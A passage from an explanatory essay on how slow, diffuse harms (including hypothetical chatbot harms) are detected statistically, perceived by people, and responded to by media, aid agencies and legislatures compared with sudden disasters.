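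A drifting baseline is a more serious problem because more data does not solve it. If hospitals change how they record medicine errors and the count rises by 1%, that is 100 extra cases a month, which looks exactly like the middle row of the table. The formula assumes that every extra month of data makes an excess easier to detect, but if nobody knows the true background to within 1%, an excess of 10 a month will never stand out, even after 75 years. Davis's team ran into this problem when they tested their system on old data. They expected an older whooping cough vaccine to cause more seizures than its replacement, and the data showed the reverse. Recorded seizure rates had been rising, most likely because the health plans were collecting more data, and the expected result appeared only when the team adjusted for the trend.

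Finally, T is only the earliest time anyone could know about the harm. Some drugs and algorithms did damage for years before anyone traced it, and others kept doing damage after the evidence was available. If nobody acts, the response lag never ends, and the total harm is the rate multiplied by the life of the product.

### Testing every week

The formula also assumes that an analyst checks the count only once. Analysts usually check every week or month, and each check can produce a false alarm by chance. At three standard deviations, 120 independent checks would give about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm. Monthly checks of a running total reuse earlier data, so the real chance is lower, but if the checks continue forever, the total will eventually cross any fixed threshold by chance.

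The statistician Abraham Wald developed a solution, the sequential probability ratio test. After each new case, it compares how well the data fit two hypotheses: no extra risk, and a specific extra risk that the analyst chose in advance. The Vaccine Safety Datalink adopted the test and soon found a problem. Davis reports that for one new childhood vaccine, the result depended on whether the team tested for a 20% increase in risk or a doubling. If the true increase is 20%, the data fit a 20% increase better than no increase, but they fit no increase better than a doubling, so two teams that chose different numbers could reach opposite conclusions about the same vaccine.

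Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, solved this by letting the data choose the size of the risk. His version, the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, needs only the number of cases so far, c, and the number expected without the product, μ. If c is larger than μ, the analyst calculates

c × ln(c / μ) − (c − μ)

and raises an alarm when the result reaches a critical value. With 20 cases where 10 were expected, it comes to 3.86. With 15 cases it is only 1.08. Kulldorff and Silva (2017), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give critical values that keep the chance of any false alarm during the whole period at 5%. The critical value is 3.63 if surveillance will stop at 20 expected cases and 4.32 if it will stop at 1,000, because a longer period has more looks to allow for. For small excesses, the critical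 values in their tables correspond to a z of about 2.4 to 2.9, so the 3 in the model is close to what real surveillance uses.

Their results can also be used to check the model's main finding. The relative risk is the number of cases with the product divided by the number expected without it. For surveillance that runs until 200 expected cases, the table compares the average number of extra cases when MaxSPRT raises the alarm with the number from the formula.

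| Relative risk | Expected cases at the alarm | Extra cases by then | Extra cases in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9 |
| 1.5 | 33 | 16.5 | 18 |

In both the exact test and the formula, a smaller risk means more people are harmed before the alarm. The formula underestimates that number for large risks, where an alarm depends on a handful of cases, but is fairly accurate for small ones. The chatbot that adds 100 cases to 10,000 has a relative risk of 1.01, far below any in the table.

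The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often uses MaxSPRT too, and the test's record is mixed. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) tried it on old insurance data from nine health plans, using five drugs with known side effects. The test detected the side effects of four of the five drugs, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and raised no alarm for two harmless drug-event pairs. But the researchers already knew which side effects to look for.

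Live surveillance has produced more false alarms. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reviewed three years in which the Vaccine Safety Datalink monitored five vaccines. Nine of its ten alarms were false, for reasons that included imprecise background rates and changes in how doctors coded diagnoses. The tenth led to a change in national vaccination policy. Davis describes an alarm that held up, for a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox that doubled the risk of seizures compared with two separate injections. One real alarm in ten may still be reasonable if checking an alarm takes little work compared with the harm of ignoring a real one.

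Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, measured how much repeated testing and a wrong baseline each contribute to false alarms. They looked for links between the 2009 swine flu vaccine and 93 conditions it could not plausibly cause, such as a bruised toe, so any alarm had to be false. A sound method should raise an alarm for about 5% of these conditions. Comparing vaccinated people with the previous year's rates, without any correction, raised one for 28%. Correcting only for repeated testing, with MaxSPRT, reduced this to 18.3%, correcting only for errors in the baseline reduced it to 10.8%, and correcting for both reduced it to 5.4%. The baseline was therefore the larger problem, at least with that comparison.

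The researchers did much better by comparing each person's weeks just after vaccination with the rest of that person's year, which gave 4.3% with no correction. But this method needs a period when the product could not be causing the harm, and that is hard to find for someone who talks to an AI assistant every day.

Even with very large numbers, an alarm still has to be investigated. *Surveillance of COVID-19 vaccine safety among elderly persons* describes weekly tests for 14 conditions in the records of 30.7 million Medicare patients. Four conditions crossed the threshold for an alarm after the Pfizer vaccine, including blood clots in the lungs, which occurred at 1.54 times the historical rate. The FDA (2021) announced the four in July 2021. Seventeen months later, it said it had found no new causal relationship between the vaccine and these conditions. In the model, the time spent working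 out whether a harm is real is part of the response lag.

### A test built from individual complaints

All these methods need a count of cases and a good estimate of how many to expect, and for many AI harms nobody has either. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that uses individual complaints about one system, such as a lender's decision software, to look for groups that the system harms more than others.

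The only background information the test needs is who uses the system. If women over 65 are 10% of a lender's applicants, they should send about 10% of the complaints. If they send 17.5%, they are overrepresented by a factor of 1.75. There are two possible explanations, which are that the system harms them more often or that they complain more readily. To separate the two, Dai and colleagues assume a limit on the second. Suppose that no group sends more than 1.25 times as many complaints per harm as the average. Then the group's relative risk, meaning its rate of harm compared with the average for all users, is at least

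1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4

If these women are at most 1.25 times as likely as the average user to complain when harmed, then the system harms them at least 40% more often. But the complaints cannot confirm that limit. If the women are 1.75 times as likely to complain, that would explain the whole pattern without any extra harm.

Complaints arrive one at a time, so this test also has to stay valid when the analyst checks it repeatedly. One version works like a gambler who bets, before each complaint arrives, that it will come from the group in question. If the group is not overrepresented beyond the chosen factor, the bets do not make money on average, and the chance that the gambler ever multiplies the original stake by 20 is at most one in 20. A large win is therefore evidence that the group is overrepresented beyond that factor. The analyst can check after every complaint without raising the false-alarm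 rate. To watch many groups at once, the analyst raises the required multiple in proportion to the number of groups.

Dai and colleagues tried this on the US government's public database of reported vaccine side effects. They sorted reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination into 29 groups by age and sex. With a threshold of twice the expected share, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on March 23, 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on May 8. Later studies confirmed that both groups were at higher risk. The researchers already knew to check for myocarditis, though they suggest that doctors' early case reports could have pointed to it at the time. Myocarditis was also a favorable case under the model because it is rare and the excess was concentrated in a few groups.

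The second trial was harder. Journalists had found that US lenders in 2019 rejected some racial groups more often than others with similar finances. No complaints system existed, so Dai and colleagues simulated one for about 183,000 rejected applicants at three large lenders, divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. They wanted to detect rejections of applicants with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. When applicants in better financial shape were more likely to complain, the betting test needed an average of 638 complaints to flag a group at a threshold of 1.2 times its expected share, and about 16,400 at a threshold of 1.8 times. A group only slightly above the threshold takes far longer to identify, because the guaranteed waiting time grows with the inverse square of the gap, as T does in the model.

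The groups that the betting test flagged had suffered harm at between 1.65 and 1.98 times the average rate, even when the simulation made financially weaker applicants, whose rejections were easier to justify, the most likely to complain. A quicker version of the test was less reliable. In one simulation, the first group it flagged averaged only 1.05 times the usual rate of harm.

The method could reveal some slow harms much earlier, because it replaces one large count with many small comparisons. But it relies on complaints, and people complain only if they suspect that something went wrong. It also detects only differences between groups. If a chatbot slightly worsened everyone's judgment, each group's share of the complaints would stay the same.

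## Experiments on whether people notice gradual change

Many writers assume that people are bad at noticing things that get worse slowly. The geographer Jared Diamond popularized the phrase "creeping normality" for this in his 2005 book *Collapse*. It describes how people accept a large change because it arrives in small steps, though they would have objected if it had come all at once.

Diamond wondered how the people of Easter Island could have cut down their last tree. He suspected that the forest shrank so slowly, over decades, that only the old could remember how much larger it had been, and that nobody thought the last few small palms were special. He was guessing at what the islanders noticed, and archaeologists dispute other parts of his account. Some think rats did much of the damage by eating the palm seeds.

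People usually illustrate creeping normality with the story that a frog jumps out of boiling water but stays in cool water that heats up slowly, until it cooks. Biologists today say both halves are false. A frog that lands in boiling water dies, and one in slowly heated water climbs out when it gets too warm. A few nineteenth-century experiments seemed to support the story, but in 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a frog stayed put only if he had first removed its brain. Experiments on frogs also can't establish whether people notice gradual change.

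### Misconduct that worsens in small steps

For years, the most direct test seemed to be four laboratory experiments in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), but one of the two researchers no longer believes the results.

In the first experiment, 76 people looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money was inside. They approved or rejected each estimate, and to approve one they signed a statement that it was accurate to within 10%. The jar always held about $10. Half the participants saw estimates that were right for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. The other half saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in the eleventh. Both groups saw identical estimates for the last six rounds. The group that had seen the gradual rise approved 52% of these, compared with 24% for the group that had seen the jump.

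That gap could mean people failed to notice the rise, or that they noticed and didn't mind. Approvers earned 4% of each estimate they accepted, but each approval had a 10% chance of being checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was badly wrong. Someone who knowingly approved a $14 estimate would gain 56 cents and lose 50 cents on average, so dishonesty was slightly profitable. Gino and Bazerman therefore ran a version with 65 people who earned a dollar for each correct judgment. Approval of the inflated estimates fell to 19% after a gradual rise and 3% after a jump. In another version, 74 people estimated the money themselves after the inflated rounds. The gradual group guessed $11.14 on average and the abrupt group $10.23, which suggests the slow rise had changed what some people in the gradual group believed.

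In February 2025 Max Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the 2009 paper. It did not confirm the original result, and he said he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He also wrote that Francesca Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he had never had the raw data. His statement is on the website of Many Co-Authors, a project in which people who published with Gino account for the data behind their joint papers. The project began after Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. A failed replication does not show that anyone falsified the 2009 data. However, FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a list of attempts to repeat published findings, includes no successful replication, so the experiments now give little reason to believe that people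 overlook misconduct that worsens gradually.

Research on how people's own misconduct develops is also mixed. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) presents small ethical lapses as leading to larger ones. In *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, Jacobs describes four later experiments in which people were more willing to commit serious corruption when the chance came suddenly than when they approached it step by step.

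### Seeing more of a problem as it shrinks

Other experiments have tested whether people's judgments change as something becomes more or less common. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a thousand dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, about half the dots were blue throughout. For others, the share of blue dots fell to 6%, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple.

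The same thing happened with more serious judgments. Participants began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to object to harmless requests when unethical ones became rare. Neither warning people about the effect nor paying them to resist it prevented it. Older adults show the effect less strongly than younger ones, perhaps partly because they tend to repeat their previous answer.

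Here, people became more likely to see a problem as it became rarer. This does not fit easily with a simple account of normalization, in which people get used to a problem and stop seeing it. Levari and his colleagues suggest this tendency may be one reason social problems seem so hard to solve. If dangerous answers from chatbots became rarer, for example, people might start to object to answers they once accepted, and public concern might hardly fall.

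The effect also works in reverse. When blue dots became more common in one version of the experiment, participants grew less willing to call a borderline dot blue. This looks like normalization, and it is the more relevant case for a slowly growing harm. People seem to judge a borderline case by comparing it with what they have seen recently, so their standards loosen as a problem grows and tighten as it shrinks. The speed of the change seems to matter less, since people's idea of blue still widened when Levari and colleagues made blue dots rare suddenly instead of gradually.

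The shifts mostly affected borderline cases. Almost everyone still saw a vivid blue dot as blue. Similarly, a chatbot that told someone to take ten times the right dose would probably alarm a reviewer, no matter how many bad answers the reviewer had already seen. Reviewers might miss ambiguous harms, such as advice that is a little too confident.

The effect also depends on whether people find out if their judgments were correct. People usually become more reluctant to report a target when it is rare. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous cells in blood, contrasts that pattern with Levari's result and attributes the difference partly to feedback. People who get feedback after each judgment tend to miss rare targets, while people who get none tend to widen their definition of the target. Reviewers who check chatbot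 conversations for subtle harm seldom find out what happened to the user, so their work is closer to Levari's experiments. A company that tracked harm by counting the conversations its reviewers flagged could then see a steady count while the true rate rose or fell. It could check for this by mixing in old conversations that reviewers had already judged and seeing whether their answers changed.

### Charts that make a gradual trend look sudden

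If people underrate slow trends, presenting the data differently might help. *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025) reports experiments with 799 people. Some saw a chart of a town's temperature over the years, and others saw a chart of whether or not the town's lake froze each winter. The trend was equally strong in both charts. Participants then said how much they thought climate change had affected the town.

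People who saw the lake chart thought the town had suffered more than people who saw the temperatures did. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54), so a random person from the lake group would give a higher rating than a random person from the temperature group about 61% of the time. According to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of the research, the lake group also thought the temperature had changed more, even though they had seen no temperatures. Results were similar with real records of lakes and temperatures.

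A follow-up with 398 people suggested why. Yes-or-no data made people think they saw a sudden change when the underlying trend was steady. The researchers' computer model supports this explanation. In the model, a viewer is likely to interpret a run of unfrozen winters as a change in how often the lake freezes, but to dismiss a slow rise in temperature as ordinary variation.

The same method could make a diffuse AI harm easier to see. A hospital system might publish whether each month's medicine errors exceeded the worst month before chatbots became popular, instead of the average. But the lake chart gives the impression of a jump that never happened, so a company or campaigner could use the method to make a trivial trend look alarming. The participants also saw many years of data in a single picture, whereas people living through a slow change have to remember what it was like before.

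### Weather and a moving idea of normal

Researchers have also tested this outside the laboratory, using climate data that covers years instead of minutes. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They counted how many mentioned the weather in each county and week, and compared this with how far the temperature was from that county's average for the same week in the 1980s. Some places had warmed or cooled much more than others since then, so the researchers could see whether people who had lived with unusual temperatures for years still tweeted about them.

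People tweeted more about cold that was unusual for the place and season, but the effect faded when the same cold recurred each year, and was gone after about five years. The response to unusual heat in humid places faded even faster, though that estimate is less certain because the sample was smaller. The pattern is consistent with people judging what is normal by the weather of roughly two to eight years ago.

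A baseline that moves like this can hide a very large change. Suppose a place warms by 0.05°C every year, and people compare each year with the weather five years earlier. After a century the place will have warmed by 5°C, but each year will still seem only about a quarter of a degree warmer than normal. When Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 climate simulations with high emissions, 26% of years in this century seemed cooler than normal on average.

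In vaccine monitoring, the baseline drifted because record-keeping changed. Here, the harm itself moves the baseline. Nobody has shown that people judge hospital admissions the way they seem to judge weather. If they did, a chatbot that added the same number of cases every month would seem like a problem for a few years, and then people would come to expect those cases. An analyst who always used the last few years as the comparison would make the same mistake. The remedy is a fixed baseline recorded before the product existed.

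Moore and colleagues tested whether people stop remarking on unusual weather because they have adapted to it. They measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Unusual cold and humid heat made those tweets more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. This suggests that people stopped commenting on the temperatures while still being bothered by them.

Twitter users are not typical of the population, and the mood of a tweet is a crude measure of well-being. The number of weather tweets also measures what people talk about more directly than what they notice, since someone may notice a fifth strange summer and have nothing new to say about it. But officials and reporters learn about many problems from what people say, so a harm that people notice but no longer mention can still get no response.

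### Four weeks with a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use of it.

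The differences between versions were fairly small and sometimes contradictory. Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier and slightly less dependent than people who had open-ended ones.

The clearest pattern was that, whichever version of the chatbot they had, people who spent more time with it each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and more likely to use it in problematic ways, and they socialized less. But the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have talked to the chatbot more. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial also cannot show how they would have fared without one.

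The trial also doesn't settle whether people notice gradual effects on themselves. A questionnaire can detect a change that the person is unaware of, because the researchers compare answers from the start and the end. But it can also miss a change if someone's idea of "often feeling lonely" shifts as they become lonelier, as the idea of blue shifted in Levari's experiments. They may then give the same answer both times. Asking users whether they liked the conversations doesn't solve this, because people sometimes approve of conversations that harm them.

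Four weeks is also short for a slow harm. Suppose a chatbot makes people steadily lonelier, by 0.05 standard deviations a month. A simple trial would need about 6,300 users and 6,300 non-users to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect after one month. After a year, the difference would be 0.6 standard deviations, and 44 people in each group would be enough. The rate is hypothetical, and a real trial would need more people because some would drop out. Still, a year-long trial of a few hundred people could detect a steady drift that a month-long trial of a thousand would probably miss. The longer trial would be harder to run, since the non-users would have to avoid chatbots for a year.

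### From individuals to institutions

All these studies measure individuals, or add up what many individuals say. A regulator or company trying to notice a slow harm over ten years is in a different position, because it has records and can compare this year with any earlier one. Moore and her colleagues could measure how much the weather had changed only because they had temperature records going back to 1981, which did not shift with public opinion.

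Institutions also have weaknesses that a lone laboratory participant does not. Staff leave, and their replacements may take the situation they find as normal. Staff also share responsibility, and Gino and Bazerman suggested that even their participants may have been more willing to approve bad estimates because they knew someone else would check one in ten.

The best-known example of normalization in an institution comes from a case history, the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). It examines why NASA launched the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing seven people. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle came home safely, and managers and engineers came to accept a little more damage, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance. NASA had recorded the damage, so a lack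 of data was not the cause. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that the cold might make the seals fail, but their managers overruled them.

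## Studies of news coverage, aid and law after sudden and slow disasters

NASA recorded damage to the space shuttle's booster seals for years before Challenger broke apart, and redesigned them afterward. Cases like this suggest that sudden disasters prompt action and slow declines do not. Economists and political scientists have tested this idea on thousands of events, mostly natural disasters, by measuring how much news coverage, aid or lawmaking follows each kind.

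### News coverage

In August 2026 the economists Thiemo Fetzer and Prashant Garg published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of how the media in one country cover natural disasters in another. They analyzed 3,769 disasters since 2016 and 135 million articles from 466 outlets in 123 countries, according to the University of Warwick's *Research finds that global media distorts coverage of climate disasters* (2026). The volume of articles about the affected country rose by 7.4% after an earthquake but did not systematically rise after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures.

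In an earlier version of the paper, *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters*, Fetzer and Garg (2025) counted foreign articles that mentioned the affected country in the three days after each disaster began. Coverage rose by 2.9% after technological disasters such as transport accidents, 2.1% after wildfires and 1.3% after storms. It also rose substantially when a disaster killed more than about 20 people, a number that a harm killing two people a week never reaches in one event.

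A three-day window is a poor way to measure coverage of slow disasters, because the start date of a drought is often a guess and few editors would send a reporter in the first three days. The pattern held when Fetzer and Garg widened the window to a week on either side, but a drought that made the news after four months would still appear to have been ignored. Floods are better evidence because they usually start quickly. They brought no systematic increase either, so suddenness alone does not attract foreign reporters.

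The University of Bonn's *Droughts and Floods Attract Little Media Attention* (2026), which counts just over 2,600 disasters, attributes coverage to dramatic pictures, high death tolls and personal ties between the affected country and the country reporting on it. In its simulations, a storm that kills 43 people in Italy gets about as much extra attention from German media as one that kills 100 in Bangladesh. A disaster's type, death toll and duration explained only about 12% of the variation in coverage, and adding the ties between countries raised this to 19%. Some of the remaining variation presumably depends on what else happened that week.

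### Aid during the Olympics

Severe disasters attract both reporters and aid, so coverage and aid would go together even if officials never watched the news. Testing whether coverage itself brings aid requires something that changes the coverage without changing the disaster. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, used the Olympic Games, which fill up news broadcasts but have no effect on how many people an earthquake kills.

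Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied 5,212 natural disasters outside the United States between 1968 and 2002. They checked whether the American television networks mentioned each disaster on the evening news and whether the US government's disaster office sent relief. They also measured how crowded the news was by counting the minutes each broadcast gave to its top three stories. On the day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in 1995, those stories took up sixteen and a half minutes of a half-hour program.

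A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. Those are large differences, since only about 10% of all disasters made the news and about 20% received relief. A disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. The effect was just as strong when Eisensee and Strömberg left out the four politically troubled summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984, which suggests that it did not arise because the Games themselves distracted officials.

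How much news coverage affects relief depends on the disaster. A huge earthquake gets relief whether or not it is on television, and a small landslide gets none either way. Across all disasters, coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. Among disasters that made the news only when little else was happening, the estimate was about 70 points, but the margin of error was wide and the true figure could be as low as 20.

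The networks covered around 30% of earthquakes and volcanic eruptions but less than 5% of droughts, epidemics and food shortages. Earthquakes and eruptions were not deadlier, and the gap widened when Eisensee and Strömberg adjusted for the numbers killed and affected. By their estimate, 38,920 people have to die in a food shortage to get the same coverage as one death in a volcanic eruption.

The 38,920 figure is imprecise because it depends heavily on how much deaths affect coverage. In the study's data, ten times as many deaths raised the chance of coverage by only about 10 percentage points. A ratio of 38,920 is between four and five tenfold increases, so it corresponds to a gap in coverage of roughly 46 points between the two kinds of disaster. If each tenfold increase added 14 points instead, the same gap would give a ratio of about 1,900. The data also include only 38 food shortages.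 The bias toward volcanoes is clearly very large, but 38,920 is too uncertain to use as an exchange rate between deaths in the two kinds of disaster.

Slow disasters fared better in getting US aid than in getting news coverage. The US sent relief to 30% of the droughts and 21% of the earthquakes. The average drought affected 5.7 million people and the average earthquake 173,000, so droughts may still have received less relief than their victims needed. Only 13% of food shortages and 12% of epidemics received relief. Officials evidently learn about some slow disasters without television. In 1985, for example, the US government set up a famine early warning system, which tracks rainfall, harvests and food prices.

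Even droughts and famines are fairly visible compared with many diffuse harms. Eisensee and Strömberg mention the economist Amartya Sen's argument that the media push governments to relieve famines at the expense of everyday hunger, which kills people every year without becoming news. Everyday hunger is missing from their data, which come from EM-DAT, an international disaster database that Fetzer and Garg also used. EM-DAT includes only events that meet a criterion such as at least ten deaths or a government declaration of emergency, and a continuing low-level harm with no clear start or end would not count as an event.

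### Governments that don't ask for help

Governments sometimes have reasons to keep a slow disaster quiet. *No relief*, a working draft by Grossman (2024), sets out why a poor country might not ask for aid it needs. Donors regard a flood as bad luck, so a government that asks for help after one seems to be responding sensibly. A drought develops over months, and donors think a competent government would have used that time to prevent the worst, so asking for help makes it look as if it failed.

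Emergency aid usually lasts a few months and goes mostly through charities. Development aid lasts for years, and donors channel more of it through governments they trust. A leader who hopes for development aid may therefore give up emergency food to look competent, and describe a drought as one of the ordinary difficulties of a poor country. In 1985 Sudan had a famine similar in size to the notorious one in Ethiopia, but the Sudanese government presented conditions as normal until it could no longer deny the famine.

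Grossman collected data on more than 500 floods and droughts in lower-income countries between 1989 and 2019, each affecting at least 1% of the population. After adjusting for the country, the year and other differences, she found that governments were 14 percentage points more likely to declare an emergency after a flood than after a drought, and 15 points more likely to request aid. Without adjustment, governments requested aid after 28% of floods and 25% of droughts. But the droughts affected 16% of the population on average and the floods 5%, so one would expect more requests after droughts if governments were not reluctant to ask.

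A simpler explanation for some of this is that nobody can say on which day a drought becomes an emergency. But Grossman's other evidence gives her account some support. She interviewed officials in Niger, surveyed 400 civil servants there, and found that they strongly preferred development aid and worked to improve how donors saw the country. Foreign ratings of a country's political and economic risk also got worse after its government declared an emergency or asked for aid in a slow disaster, but not in a fast one.

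The US was 18 percentage points more likely to offer aid when a government had formally requested it. Slow disasters are recorded less completely. The database had no death toll for 92% of the droughts in Grossman's sample, compared with 17% of the floods, and a drought without a recorded death toll cannot meet a threshold of 20 deaths.

An AI company might face a similar choice. It can present itself as having responded quickly when it reports a sudden malfunction, but if it reports that its product has been making users slightly worse off for three years, people will ask why it didn't act sooner.

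### Focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. Thomas Birkland defined it more strictly in the 1990s and, in *After Disaster*, tested the definition on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster*, a 2021 paper by DeLeo, Taylor, Birkland and colleagues, lists the parts of the definition. The event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm. The harm is concentrated in one place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

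A diffuse harm cannot meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, so research on focusing events cannot show that diffuse harms never reach the agenda. Kingdon thought problems could also reach it through indicators, statistics that show a problem getting worse, although he believed that indicators usually need something more dramatic to draw attention to the problem. DeLeo and colleagues add that a rapid rise in the numbers can act much like a focusing event. COVID-19 was neither sudden nor confined to one place, so it met only part of Birkland's definition, but it dominated the news and Congress within months.

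Events with few victims can also draw political attention. Avian influenza never infected more than about 120 people a year after the 2003 outbreak, yet Congress mentioned emerging diseases significantly more often in quarters with more human cases. This fits the argument by Slovic and his colleagues that the response to an event depends on what it signals.

Attention to a disaster does not always lead to new law. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress ended years of deadlock over oil-spill legislation and passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The attacks of September 11, 2001 transformed aviation security around the world. School shootings, by contrast, attract enormous attention but do not often change policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to conflict between opposing sides, each of which floods the debate with its own account of the problem and its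 own solution, partly to keep the other side's off the agenda.

Policy change is more likely when the damage is severe or widespread, or when the event is sudden and officials can claim nobody foresaw it, which lets them act without admitting fault. A single event is often not enough, and some research that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests that governments act once they have accumulated experience of the same problem. Repetition does not seem to reduce news coverage, at least in the short run. Eisensee and Strömberg found that networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days.

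Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, explains that interest groups often try to expand or contain an issue after a disaster, and that the results depend partly on which groups work in that field. Earthquakes have a community of seismologists and engineers who want stronger buildings. Birkland's lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare compare what witnesses told Congress at different hearings. At hearings about a specific earthquake, witnesses talked mainly about disaster relief, while at other earthquake hearings they talked mainly about the federal program for reducing earthquake damage. At hurricane hearings, they talked mainly about relief whether or not the hearing concerned a specific hurricane.

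If that pattern is general, a disaster may turn the conversation toward its victims and away from prevention. DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster doesn't prove that anyone learned from the disaster, because many such laws just give more money to existing programs. They examined the eleven laws on COVID-19 that Congress passed between March and August 2020. These paid for testing, sick leave, business loans and much else, but none was meant to prevent another pandemic. Congress was still in the middle of the emergency at the time.

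### Gun laws after mass shootings

The best comparison of concentrated and spread-out deaths comes from American gun violence, because both kinds have a similar cause and are dealt with by the same legislatures. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers every gun bill in the fifty state legislatures from 1990 to 2014, 20,409 in all, of which 3,199 became law. It compares states before and after 169 mass shootings with states that had none at the time. It counts an incident as a mass shooting if the shooter killed at least four people and the killings were unconnected with gangs, drugs or other crime, and it excludes most family killings.

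Mass shootings accounted for 0.13% of American gun deaths and 0.34% of gun murders. A single mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills over the next year in the state where it happened, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Luca and colleagues estimated that one death in a mass shooting has the same effect on the number of bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. They call the estimate imprecise. Quartz's *Harvard researchers uncover what happens with US gun laws after mass shootings* reported a ratio of 66 from an earlier draft. The victims of mass shootings also differ from other murder victims, which may explain some of the difference in response.

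For every mass-shooting victim, about 290 people died in other gun murders. Even if legislators gave each mass-shooting death 125 times as much weight, the other murders would have more than twice as much total influence on gun legislation. This calculation is rough, but it shows that a spread-out harm can get little response per death and still get a good deal overall, provided that somebody counts the deaths.

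In states where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Luca and colleagues found no significant change in states that Democrats controlled. They found no significant increase anywhere in laws that tightened restrictions, except after shootings that killed ten or more people, a result based on only eleven cases. The results for enacted laws are less reliable than those for bills, because the people hired to classify the laws agreed clearly enough on only 37% of them for the researchers to use. The method also misses any national response, because it compares states with one another.

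Legislators who loosened the rules may have believed they were fixing the problem. After the 2018 shooting at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state allowed some teachers to carry guns in class, reasoning that armed staff could stop an attacker. People who favor gun control think the law makes schools more dangerous. The disaster made legislators act, but they chose the solution their party already preferred. ProMarket reports a similar pattern in a later study of more than 15,000 state gun bills from 2011 to 2022. After a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022, two Republican state representatives backed a higher minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles. The bill died, and the researchers found that such defections remained rare as mass shootings became more frequent.

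### Road deaths after September 2001

People's reactions to a sudden disaster can also do harm. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans avoided flying, and some drove instead, although driving is much more dangerous per mile. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared the following twelve months with earlier years and found more fatal road accidents than usual in every month. In 2006 he estimated that about 1,500 additional people had died on the roads, around six times the number of passengers and crew killed on the four hijacked planes.

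Jenny Su and colleagues disputed the explanation in 2009. They found that the rise in road deaths in late 2001 was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, and that drivers there were more often under the influence of alcohol or drugs. They suggested that stress was the cause. Under either explanation, the concentrated harm of the attacks led to a diffuse one that few people noticed at the time. Around 42,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year, so 1,500 more was an increase of less than 4%, spread across the country over a year.

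Deaths like these reduce the net benefit of any useful reforms that follow a disaster. In the chatbot model, the sudden event was no worse than the gradual harms if the reforms after it spared 530 people. If frightened people then gave up a safe technology for a more dangerous one and 600 of them came to harm, the sudden event would be worse again.

### Whether anyone fixes the cause

The studies are good evidence that sudden, deadly events get more attention than slow ones, and the Olympics results are strong evidence that attention brings money. Neither finding is much help in judging whether the same harm becomes less likely to happen again. Luca and colleagues hoped to use mass shootings to test whether the laws passed afterward saved lives, but there were too few shootings for the method to work.

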